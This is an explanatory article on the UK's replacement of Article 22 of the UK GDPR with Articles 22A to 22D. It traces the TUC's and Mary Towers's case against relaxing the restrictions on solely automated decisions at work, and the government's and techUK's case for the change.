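# Mary Towers, the TUC and the UK data protection reform fight over automated decisions

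## What Article 22 protected and how the law was changed

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, restricted important decisions made about people by machines alone. From 2021 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, opposed successive government plans to relax the article. Mary Towers, an employment rights policy officer, led the TUC's project on AI in the employment relationship and put its case to Parliament in 2023. She was previously an employment lawyer and writer, with particular experience of working for trade unions. According to the TUC, she left in May 2025. The change she had argued against became law that June.

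Automated decision-making (ADM) means using computer processing of data to reach a decision about a person. Much of it also involves people, as when software ranks job applicants and a recruiter picks from the top. Article 22 covered only solely automated decisions, in which no human takes a meaningful part. At work, ADM is one part of algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, direct, monitor, assess, pay or dismiss workers. Such software often relies on profiling, which the UK GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including performance at work, reliability and behaviour. The law places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data describe.

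### The old restriction

The UK GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as the UK kept and amended it after Brexit, and its formal title is still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gave people a right not to have computers alone make decisions about them, whether or not the software used profiling, if those decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right did not cover automated decisions with only trivial effects, or significant decisions that a person had really made.

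Organisations looked to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, for the meaning of "solely". Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), typing in the data did not count as human involvement in the decision, and neither did a "token gesture" at the end. For a decision not to be solely automated, somebody had to review it before it took effect and have discretion to alter it. In one workplace example, a system monitors a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift from that data, which makes the decision solely automated. In another, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness, but the decision is not solely automated because an HR manager reviews the record before issuing a warning.

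The line between those two cases could be hard to draw. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* lists three kinds of reviewer who cause problems: those without the authority to change the result, those without the time to check it, and those who don't understand what the system did. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a third party's credit score could itself count as a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily enough.

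A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status or rights, such as entitlement to housing benefit. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. The ICO told organisations in doubt to consider, among other things, the person's finances, health, reputation and employment opportunities. Recruitment without human intervention qualified, as did choosing interviewees purely on the results of an online aptitude test, but television recommendations did not.

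Article 22 never banned such decisions outright. It allowed them on any of three grounds:

- **Contract.** The decision had to be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The ICO read "necessary" with some give: automation did not have to be essential, but it did have to be a targeted and reasonable way of meeting the contract, and the least intrusive one reasonably available.
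- **Authorisation by law.** No statute had to mention automation. A general statutory or common law power could be enough, if automation was the most appropriate way to use it and the organisation could show that this was reasonable.
- **Explicit consent.** Consent had to be freely given and informed, so the request had to explain that the decision would be entirely automated. An employer would struggle with "freely given", since a worker who needs the job is badly placed to refuse.

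The safeguards depended on the ground the organisation relied on for the decision. If it relied on contract or consent, the person could obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relied on legal authority, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, headed *Automated decision-making authorised by law*, required it to notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision. The person then had one month to ask the organisation to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated, and the organisation had to report the outcome in writing.

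Stricter rules applied to special category data, meaning data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, biometrics used for identification, health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation could base a solely automated decision on this data only if it had one of the three grounds and also either the person's explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest.

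Controllers also had more general duties. They had to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk use of personal data. This duty was broader than Article 22 because it also covered systematic and extensive profiling used for significant decisions, even when a human made the final decision. Controllers had to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They had to give the same details to anyone who made a subject access request, which is a request for the data an organisation holds about the person asking.

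### From consultation to commencement

The reform began with a consultation called "Data: a new direction", which a minister announced in a statement published as UK Parliament's *Data* (2021). The consultation raised the option of removing Article 22 entirely. Most respondents objected, and the government decided to rewrite it instead through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill). Woodhouse and Conway (2023) recount in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, written for the House of Commons Library, that the government called off the first version's second reading after Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership, then withdrew that version and introduced a largely identical one. The replacement passed the Commons, but UK Parliament's record shows that it was still unfinished in the Lords on 29 May 2024, five weeks before the general election, and it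 went no further.

The incoming Labour government wrote its own Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill). Fiona Maclean and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins, writing in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), judged it slightly less extensive overall than its predecessor, but the bill kept the plan to relax the rules on ADM. DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) gives the date of Royal Assent, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) gives the start date for the ADM provisions.

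| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September to 19 November 2021 | Consultation, "Data: a new direction" |
| 18 July 2022 | Government introduces the first DPDI Bill |
| 8 March 2023 | Government withdraws it and introduces the DPDI (No. 2) Bill |
| 29 November 2023 | The second version completes its Commons stages |
| 6 December 2023 | It enters the Lords |
| May to July 2024 | The Bill falls with the general election |
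| 23 October 2024 | Government introduces the DUA Bill |
| 19 June 2025 | Royal Assent: the Bill becomes the DUA Act |
| 5 February 2026 | The new ADM rules come into force |

The new rules cover only decisions taken on or after 5 February 2026. Earlier decisions keep the old safeguards.

### Articles 22A to 22D

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with four new articles. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the solicitor Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework led by safeguards. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the old conditions now apply only to decisions that use special category data.

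Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute roughly what the ICO had already asked for, and Maclean and colleagues did not consider it a radical departure. The article adds a requirement to consider how far profiling produced the decision when judging whether human involvement was meaningful. In January 2025 Maclean and colleagues could not tell what that would mean in practice. The natural reading is that the more a decision rests on a profile, the harder it is to show that a person contributed anything. The threshold of legal or similarly significant effect is unchanged.

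What survives of the restriction is in Article 22B. A significant decision that uses special category data, even in part, may not be solely automated unless it meets one of two conditions:

- the decision rests entirely on data to whose processing the person has explicitly consented; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

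On its face, the consent condition is a little tighter than before. An organisation relying on a contract could previously get the person's consent for the sensitive data alone, but consent must now cover all the personal data used in the decision.

Article 22B's second bar applies to all kinds of personal data. It prohibits controllers from taking significant decisions solely by automated means if they rely, even partly, on "recognised legitimate interests". Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, and the DUA Act created this new one. An organisation using it does not have to weigh its own interests against those of the person affected. The basis covers a list of purposes that includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime, as Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains.

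Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to the old ones, but they now apply uniformly and include the duty to inform. The written notice and one-month window in section 14 are gone. Under the explanatory notes, controllers can inform people through either personalised notifications or general notices, as long as the information is clear and easy to find. Public Law Project feared that a line in an obscure online privacy notice would come to count as notice of a decision.

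Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying whether a given kind of case counts as having meaningful human involvement, and whether a given kind of decision counts as having a similarly significant effect. The regulations may also add safeguards, set out how and when controllers must provide the existing ones, and specify that particular measures are insufficient. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The powers over definitions matter most, because they can remove decisions from the regime altogether. Public Law Project gave the example of an automatic suspension of Universal Credit while officials investigate a predicted fraud risk, which ministers could class as an interim step and therefore not significant. The Article 22D powers have existed since Royal Assent, more than seven months before the other changes took effect, according to an annotation to the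 official text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

Much of this scheme came from the DPDI Bill, including the powers over definitions. The wording differs most clearly on the power over safeguards. The DPDI version let ministers act "by adding or varying safeguards", and the government maintained that they could not use it to weaken anyone's protection. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers was unconvinced. In a speech on 27 March 2024, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition for Labour, sided with the committee, arguing that a power to vary safeguards could weaken them as well as strengthen them (Parallel Parliament, 2024). She and three other peers also signed an amendment that would have let ministers amend Articles 22A to 22C only if they kept existing protections for children's data (UK Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital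 Information Bill*). The DUA Act drops the word "varying" and forbids ministers to use the safeguards power to amend Article 22C.

The official notes to the DPDI Bill and the DUA Act also differ on telling people about decisions. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party complained in committee that the DPDI notes called for notification "where appropriate" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2023). The notes to the DUA Act treat clear and accessible information as the key requirement but leave its form to the controller.

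### An invented courier under both laws

In this invented example, a courier delivers meals through an app. The company's software gives each courier a fraud score based on delivery times, refund claims and location traces, and closes any account whose score passes a threshold. It closes her account without anyone at the company looking at the case. The score uses no special category data.

Suppose this happens on 4 February 2026, the last day of the old rules. The closure is solely automated and costs the courier her income, so Article 22 applies and the company needs one of the three grounds. Legal authority looks weak. The ICO's example of automated fraud detection concerned financial firms with a regulatory duty to prevent crime, and a meal-delivery app would struggle to point to a similar duty. Consent buried in the sign-up terms is hardly freely given. The remaining ground is contract,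 and the two sides would dispute whether the automated decision was necessary for it. The company would cite the number of accounts it has to watch, and the courier would reply that a person could check the few that the software proposes to close. If she won, the closure would be unlawful however accurate the score, and she could still demand human intervention and contest the result if she lost.

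If the closure happens on 6 February instead, the company no longer has to win that argument. It needs only a lawful basis for using the data, and Maclean and colleagues quote the ICO's view that organisations can now rely on ordinary legitimate interests, which still means weighing the company's interest against the courier's. Article 22B prevents the company from relying on the recognised interest in preventing crime, a tempting basis for an anti-fraud system. With a valid basis, the company may close the account without any human involvement. Article 22C then entitles the courier to be told about the decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest it. The company doesn't have to reopen her account while she waits, and the old article didn't require that either. In practice, the courier now has to act first by asking for a human, whereas previously the company had to justify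 leaving humans out.

If a manager approves the closure by clicking through a queue without opening the file, the click is a token gesture and the decision is still solely automated under both the old law and Article 22A. The company therefore cannot use the click to avoid the safeguards. The old law also restricted such decisions, but as Public Law Project pointed out, the restriction no longer covers those that use no special category data, so the courier gets only the safeguards. If the manager had read the file and had the power to keep the account open, both laws would have treated the decision as a human one, and neither law's safeguards for automated decisions would have applied.

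Finally, suppose the score draws on health data, such as the medical reasons the courier gave for cancelled shifts. The old and new laws are nearly the same here. The company must show either that she explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or that there is both a substantial public interest and either contractual necessity or legal authority. If the manager clicked without reading, the restriction would still apply in full, because that is not meaningful involvement. The same rules would apply if the score drew on her trade union membership.

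## The TUC's case against the change

The TUC had settled most of its position before there was a bill. In its November 2021 response to the government's consultation, it opposed removing Article 22 and, in principle, any reduction in people's data rights. The response drew on the TUC's manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, and on a legal report it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters. *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution* set out values for the use of AI at work and the legal changes needed to uphold them.

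The TUC did not think the existing law worked well. It thought the exceptions to Article 22 were so unclear that workers might have to go to court to find out what their rights were. There was little guidance or case law on when using data was "necessary" for an employment contract, so an employer could try to claim that almost any use was. Allen and Masters pointed out that employers owed workers "meaningful information about the logic involved" only when a decision fell within Article 22. Even then, they said, a general description of the software would satisfy the duty, so someone could lose a job through a decision they would never really understand.

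### The argument of the 2023 briefing

The TUC's 2023 briefing for MPs on the second DPDI Bill begins with the imbalance of power at work. An employer controls the job and decides what data to collect, while workers often have little say over that data and know little about how their employer uses it. The TUC presented data protection law as a way to partly correct this imbalance. It valued Article 22 in particular because a solely automated decision removes human influence at the point where the decision matters most to the worker.

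The TUC's main objection was that the law would go from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to generally permitting them, with safeguards. As in the courier's case, workers would have to challenge decisions that employers previously had to justify.

The government was not planning another law to fill the gap. Its March 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply a set of AI principles, without putting those principles into law. The TUC concluded that the protections already in the UK GDPR had become more important, just as ministers proposed to weaken them. In a TUC press release that April, its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, accused ministers of refusing to regulate AI while "watering down important protections".

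The TUC admitted in the briefing that the existing exceptions were "too uncertain and undefined". It proposed keeping the prohibition and defining the exceptions through statutory guidance, which the government would prepare with unions and other groups. The guidance would explain when an employer could rely on the employment contract and how much human intervention took a decision outside Article 22. This was a good answer to the argument that the article should be relaxed because it was unclear, since ministers could have clarified it without reversing the default. But guidance could only have encouraged a narrower reading of the contract exception, and removing the exception would have required legislation.

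In the briefing, the TUC wrongly told MPs that the Bill replaced Articles 21 and 22. Clause 11 replaced only Article 22. The Bill left in place Article 21, which gives people a right to object when an organisation uses their data for its legitimate interests or for a public task. The mistake overstates what workers stood to lose, though perhaps not by much, because Article 21 does not help a worker whose employer relies on the employment contract as its legal basis for using their data, as the TUC had noted in 2021.

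The briefing covered much more than Article 22. The TUC objected to ministers' power to decide what counted as meaningful human involvement, and to the new "recognised legitimate interests". It also warned that the reform could endanger the EU's data adequacy decision and breach the UK's trade agreement with the EU. When Towers appeared before MPs, she spent most of her time on the parts about impact assessments and access to data.

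### Towers and Pakes before the committee

Towers gave evidence to the Public Bill Committee on 10 May 2023 alongside Andrew Pakes, a deputy general secretary of Prospect, a union for scientific, technical and professional workers. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, put the direct question about automated decision-making to Pakes, asking how the new rules would affect workers. He replied that almost all of Britain's major competitors, including the United States, were choosing more scrutiny of automated decisions while the Bill diluted existing protections. He then turned to surveillance software and impact assessments. Earlier he had said he would probably have put these matters in an employment bill.

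When Peacock asked about workers' collective rights, Towers said that the Bill would reduce them, mainly by cutting back DPIAs. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, an organisation carrying out a DPIA had to seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". Unions used this requirement to get involved in decisions about new technology before an employer introduced it. Towers described it as an obligation to consult, which is a little stronger than the text, because "where appropriate" lets the employer decide that consultation is not needed.

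Towers then turned to subject access requests. The law allowed an employer to refuse a request that was "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and the Bill changed the test to "vexatious or excessive". Towers feared that employers would use the new wording to refuse anyone who asked more than once. She explained that a worker may have good reason to ask again, having learned from the first answer what else to ask for. For example, the invented courier whose account the delivery company's software closed might learn from her first request that she had a fraud score, and only then know to ask for the refund claims and location traces behind it.

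Towers also wanted rights that the Bill did not contain. She thought unions should be able to act for groups of workers as their data representatives, and workers should have the same rights over their data as their employers have. Workers could then pool their data and look for patterns that no individual could see, such as a gender pay gap.

She returned to pay when Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, asked about apps that favour workers who are always logged on. She said two drivers might cover the same distance in the same time and receive different pay because an algorithm had worked out how long certain groups tend to wait before accepting a job. If those groups differed by sex or race, the software could reproduce existing inequalities without anyone intending it. She presented this as a possibility and did not name a company that did it. She added that the problem extended well beyond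 the gig economy.

When asked how common workplace surveillance was, Towers cited TUC polling in which about 60% of workers perceived some form of monitoring. The poll measured workers' beliefs about monitoring, which is much broader than automated decision-making, so it doesn't show how many employers let software make significant decisions. She also cited European Commission research that estimated 20% of people in Germany and 35% in Spain were under algorithmic management, and acknowledged that it did not cover the UK.

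Very little of this evidence concerned Article 22 directly, but a worker can hardly use the right to contest an automated decision without the rights that Towers discussed. The worker has to know that software made the decision, what data it used and roughly how it weighed them. Access requests can supply those facts afterwards, and a DPIA can reveal some of them beforehand. One person's file will rarely be enough to show discrimination, because that requires a comparison with other people. Alexandra Sinclair of Public Law Project, who appeared on the next panel, told MPs that people depend on access requests to exercise every other data right. She cited the litigation by Uber and Ola drivers, and said access requests had enabled the drivers to find out how the companies had treated them.

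### The Uber and Ola rulings

The TUC had already relied on Uber drivers in 2021, when it told the government that drivers dismissed by algorithm had used Article 22 to win reinstatement. This was weak evidence. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Uber had not defended the case and said it would contest the court's default judgment. The Amsterdam District Court found in Uber's favour in a separate case that the company did defend. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber told the judges that software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

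On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in one of three linked judgments. The British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the drivers. Four of them had received messages from Uber saying it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

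The court held that Uber had breached Article 22 in those three cases. Losing access to the app ended the drivers' contracts and their income from Uber, so the effect was plainly significant. Uber had also profiled the drivers by evaluating their reliability and behaviour with software. The remaining question was whether Uber's employees had really taken part in the decisions. Uber could not explain how they had influenced them, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. TaxiPoint adds that the reviewers worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The judges concluded that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer.

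The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. Each outcome therefore depended on what Uber's staff had done, even though Uber's written procedure required human review in every case.

The other two judgments concerned access to information. Six drivers had asked Uber, and three had asked Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the requests across the three cases. The companies had to disclose in general terms the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, with enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They could withhold some details, but they could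 not refuse everything by claiming that their algorithms were trade secrets.

Metikoš nevertheless calls the result a partial victory. The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. Under this reading, if a manager relies heavily on a software score but makes the final decision, the worker has no right to learn how the software produced the score. Metikoš prefers the broader view of the same provision that the Austrian regulator took in 2020.

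Enforcement took longer still. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April ruling. The court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties in a case about two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, plus €4,000 for each day of delay.

These rulings strongly support the TUC's argument about access to information, because without that access the drivers could not have tested Uber's account of its human reviewers. They give weaker support for keeping the prohibition. British courts do not have to follow them, although the judges applied the EU version of Article 22, which closely matched the UK version at the time. More importantly, the case depended on whether human involvement was meaningful, and the DPDI Bill kept that test. A British court applying the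 Bill could also have dismissed the Krakow reviews as symbolic. Uber would then have been at fault for giving the drivers neither an adequate explanation nor a chance to respond, but with proper safeguards it could have left the decision to the software.

The prohibition has since had a larger effect in the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Uber replied that suspensions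 were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

### Three weaknesses

Article 22 may never have stopped many employers from automating decisions, because they could rely on its contract exception. The TUC warned in 2021 that this exception might be interpreted broadly, and even suggested that Article 22 gave workers no protection when an employer relied on it. That was an overstatement, because workers could still demand human intervention, as the TUC acknowledged in its 2023 briefing. This right also makes the two laws more similar, since workers would have kept a right to human review under the Bill where automation really was necessary for the contract. Workers stood to lose if their employers could not show that it was necessary. Nobody knew how many workers were in that position, because the exception was so poorly defined.

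Towers also told the committee that unions reported very low awareness among employers of the obligation to carry out a DPIA and of what it involved. When Peacock asked for specific examples of unions using DPIA consultation successfully, Towers praised Prospect's guidance and its training for representatives, but did not name a workplace where consultation had changed a system. In 2021 the TUC had reported that DPIAs did not routinely check for discrimination. This suggests the Bill would have weakened protection less in practice than on paper. It does not justify weakening the duty, and Towers argued that employers needed educating about it.

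A more basic doubt is whether data rights are the right tool for workers. Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers?*, reviewed union documents and interviewed representatives of 15 British unions, including the TUC, in 2021. They found that unions valued data rights but saw their limits. These rights belong to individuals, while unions deal with problems that a workforce shares. They also focus attention on the technology, which can distract from who holds power in the workplace. Some interviewees worried that negotiating over a surveillance system would help legitimise it.

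Dencik and colleagues conclude that data rights matter most where workers already have a say in how their workplace runs. They cite research showing that works councils in Germany have negotiated rules for evaluating data-driven tools. They report that the Communication Workers Union let Royal Mail introduce a scanning system on condition that the company did not link the system's data to pay. Among the legal scholars they discuss, Abraha doubts that consultation through impact assessments will achieve much while the employer decides when consultation is appropriate, and Calacci and Stein want regulation to focus on increasing workers' power.

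This criticism gives little support to the Bill, which did nothing to strengthen collective bargaining. The unions also did not agree that bargaining could replace legislation. A Communication Workers Union representative pointed out that collective agreements are not legally binding, so employers can abandon one when it no longer suits them. The study also deliberately left out platform work, where drivers are among those who have made the best use of data rights. Dencik and colleagues accept that these rights are useful where there is no collective agreement, and mention that the UK Supreme Court had ruled against Deliveroo riders who wanted a union to bargain for them.

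### The model AI Bill

The TUC shared much of this scepticism. Its interviewee in that study called collective bargaining the most effective and practical solution to many of the problems with data-driven tools. Its 2021 response had already called for stronger individual rights and a duty to consult unions, and on 18 April 2024 the TUC published a full draft law on the same lines, the Artificial Intelligence (Employment and Regulation) Bill. Allen, Masters and their colleagues drafted it with comments from a committee that included unions, researchers, the industry body techUK and MPs from several parties, according to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*. Towers was the committee's deputy chair and secretary, and also led the TUC's AI working group of 21 unions.

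The draft covered "high-risk" decisions, defined by the same threshold as Article 22. It applied to decisions based on AI systems, not only solely automated ones, which addresses the gap Metikoš identified. Workers and jobseekers would have a right to human review and to a personalised statement explaining how AI was making high-risk decisions about them. A worker whose manager had relied on a fraud score could ask about the score without first proving that the manager had merely rubber-stamped it.

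The collective provisions went well beyond the DPIA rules. Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system before and after introducing it, and review the assessment every 12 months. They would also have to publish a register of the AI systems they used and consult unions before deploying a high-risk system, under a duty modelled on the existing one for collective redundancies. Unions would have a right to the data about their members that employers used in AI decision-making, a version of the collective access Towers had asked MPs for in 2023.

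The draft would let workers take many of these claims to an employment tribunal, which could award compensation, and would protect employees against unfair dismissal by AI. In discrimination cases, it would reverse the burden of proof but give employers a defence if they had properly audited the system. It would also provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could test new systems under supervision.

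The TUC supported the draft with a YouGov survey of 1,451 working adults from April 2024. In it, 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, and 86% opposed using AI to decide whom to dismiss. This suggests the draft's aims were popular, but respondents were not judging its detailed duties or what they would cost employers. The draft would also give less protection to people in workplaces without a union, who would gain its rights to review and explanation but have little use for the union's rights to data and consultation.

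## The case for allowing more automated decisions

Ministers agreed with the TUC that Article 22 was unclear. The TUC wanted guidance on when employers could use the article's exceptions, but ministers wanted most automated decisions to need no exception.

Julia Lopez, then the data minister, told MPs at the Bill's second reading on 17 April 2023 that the data protection rules were "too vague, too complex and too confusing". She said the Bill would make clear when organisations could use ADM and when people could ask for a human, for instance over an insurance price or a job application. As evidence of confusion, she cited two figures that did not concern Article 22. A report said 81% of European publishers were unknowingly breaching the GDPR, and one in five British marketing professionals said in a poll that they knew nothing about it.

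Sir John Whittingdale had taken over as minister by 16 May, when the Public Bill Committee debated the ADM clause. He told the committee that widening the lawful grounds and clarifying the safeguards would "boost confidence that the responsible use of this technology is lawful" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). On this view, the old article deterred organisations from automating even where the law might have allowed it.

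A good argument for the reform is that the old contract exception depended on whether automation was necessary, which has little to do with whether a decision is accurate or fair. The invented courier's company could have lost on that point even if its fraud score had been perfectly reliable. The reform would also apply the same safeguards whatever the legal ground.

Reviewing decisions only on request also costs less than reviewing every one. If an employer's software rejects 1,000 job applicants and 40 of them ask for a human, recruiters have 40 files to read instead of 1,000 and can spend longer on each. This does little harm if the applicants whom the software wrongly rejected are among the 40, but much more if they never learn that software rejected them or don't think it worth objecting.

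The wider aim was growth, and when Towers and Andrew Pakes of Prospect gave evidence to the committee, Whittingdale asked them whether growth would benefit their members. Pakes said that good deployment of technology could improve people's jobs and make the economy more productive. Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour on the Bill, quoted him on 16 May and added that the key was the phrase "good deployment".

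### techUK's support

techUK, a trade body with more than 900 members in the technology sector, backed both Bills. Its written submission to the 2023 committee described the ADM clause as separating low-risk uses, such as personalised services, from high-risk ones, such as mortgage reviews and hiring. People would be able to contest a decision only if it had a legal or significant effect. But Article 22 already had that threshold and had never covered trivial decisions. The clause changed the rules for the high-risk group.

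The submission also described the change as following Dutch approaches. But the Amsterdam ruling against Uber, weeks earlier, did not support lifting the prohibition.

techUK's *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) offers more examples. The US Department of Veterans Affairs cut the time it took to process paper letters by 90%. The software company Intuit matches customers with suitable tax specialists and bookkeepers. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that its models for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. These are real benefits, but sorting letters and finding someone a bookkeeper are hardly significant decisions about a person. The fraud models come closer, though software can flag a suspicious claim and leave the decision to an official. A better example for techUK would have been a useful system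 that Article 22 had stopped.

techUK's more persuasive point is about consistency. An organisation that applies the same rules to everyone can examine those rules and correct them, which is harder when many managers each use their own judgement. techUK also accepted that AI could amplify existing inequalities, and said that a right to human review must play a role in significant decisions. It was therefore asking for review to remain available, though not for a human to take part in every decision.

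### What the change was worth

In the March 2023 impact assessment for the DPDI Bill, officials estimated that the AI and machine learning measures, which included the changes to Article 22, would save businesses about £2.6 million a year in compliance costs. The estimate ranged from £0.3 million to £7.3 million.

Nearly all of this was money firms would save on legal advice. Officials started with 375,000 businesses that used personal data with AI and assumed that 15% of them, about 56,000, found the rules unclear. At £935 a year each, those firms would spend roughly £53 million on advice. Officials then assumed that the measures affected 20% of that advice and would cut the cost of that share by a quarter, which gives the £2.6 million. They attributed £1.3 million a year to one clarification, that the ADM safeguards apply to profiling only when it leads to a significant decision without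 meaningful human involvement. They admitted they had little evidence for the percentage behind that figure.

The assessment also overstates what the 15% shows. The survey asked about the ICO's guidance on data protection law in general, but the assessment presents the figure as the share of firms that found Article 22 and the related guidance unclear.

Automation has benefits beyond savings on lawyers. Officials estimated productivity gains separately, for a wider group of reforms meant to remove barriers to innovation. But the AI measures made up only about 2% of the £129.3 million a year that officials expected businesses to save on compliance. Changes to subject access requests accounted for £59.1 million, more than 20 times as much, so Towers had good reason to spend so much of her evidence on access to data.

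The reforms could also have led the EU to withdraw its data adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK. The government thought the UK could make the reforms and keep the decision. Officials estimated that if the EU withdrew it, the UK would lose £210 million to £420 million a year in exports, on top of one-off costs. They did not estimate how likely this was. But if the change to the rules on automated decisions raised the chance by one percentage point, the expected loss would be £2.1 million to £4.2 million a year, about as much as the AI measures were supposed to save on compliance.

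The headline figures for the two laws are a poor guide to the value of the ADM changes. Officials valued the whole DPDI Bill at £4.7 billion over ten years, but the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises such estimates, found that the main impact came from digital identity measures. The best estimate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024) is £10.6 billion, within a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion. That total includes schemes unrelated to Article 22, such as a digital map of underground pipes and cables.

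### Labour in opposition and in government

Peacock also wanted Britain to lead on AI. She cited a PwC estimate that AI could raise the country's GDP in 2030 by up to 10.3%. But she argued that any change to Article 22 had to maintain its principles and in some cases strengthen them, and that the clause did the opposite. She said she could not support it.

None of the amendments Peacock moved to the clause would have restored the prohibition. They would have limited ministers' powers over the definitions and required organisations to tell people about their rights. They would also have extended protection to "decision subjects", people affected by an automated decision that did not use their own data. One of her examples was a recruitment agency that rejects candidates because a model trained on volunteers' mental health data predicts, from the candidates' social media feeds, that they will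 take long absences.

Whittingdale replied that anyone identifiable was already a data subject. That seems right for the candidates, because the agency would be using their feeds. It is less clear whether a prediction about someone's mental health gets the same stricter protection as health data. Whittingdale's answer works less well for another of her examples, a decision about gritting roads or police patrols that affects a whole neighbourhood.

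Labour then introduced a similar clause in its own Bill. It justified the Bill in almost the same words the Conservatives had used, claiming that complex regulation was stopping firms and consumers from benefiting fully from data. The Bill's aims included supporting "the safe deployment of new technology" while maintaining high standards of protection. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had criticised the powers in the Conservative Bill from the opposition front bench in March 2024, was speaking for the government in the Lords by that December.

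Labour's position had changed, most clearly on ministers' powers. Peacock had objected to letting the Secretary of State alone amend "things as fundamental as the safeguards", and to the power to change the definitions. In government, Labour dropped the power to vary safeguards but kept the one over definitions. It also removed the prohibition after earlier voting against its removal, although its amendments in 2023 had already concentrated on the safeguards that would replace the prohibition. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, complained to the Lords that Labour in opposition had been "very much for" stronger protection for children, which she was now struggling to get ministers to accept (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

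### Prohibition or permission

The two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk when it is unclear whether a decision should be automated. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that the DUA Bill put the burden on individuals rather than companies. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, saw no justification for the change while it was so uncertain what AI would make possible.

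Opponents cited examples of harm. Peacock pointed to the algorithm that set A-level results in 2020, when almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had anticipated, and to a reported Amazon recruitment tool that penalised women. These examples show why automated decisions need controls, but the A-level algorithm was used even though Article 22 was in force. Reformers cited examples of useful automation and surveys showing general confusion about data protection. Neither side showed how many useful or harmful systems Article 22 had prevented.

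The ICO already read the contract exception fairly flexibly, so much of the deterrent probably came from doubt about the law. The TUC's proposed guidance might have removed that doubt. Reformers could reply that, even with guidance, an employer would still have to prove that a system was necessary, however well it treated people.

### Contesting a decision after losing income

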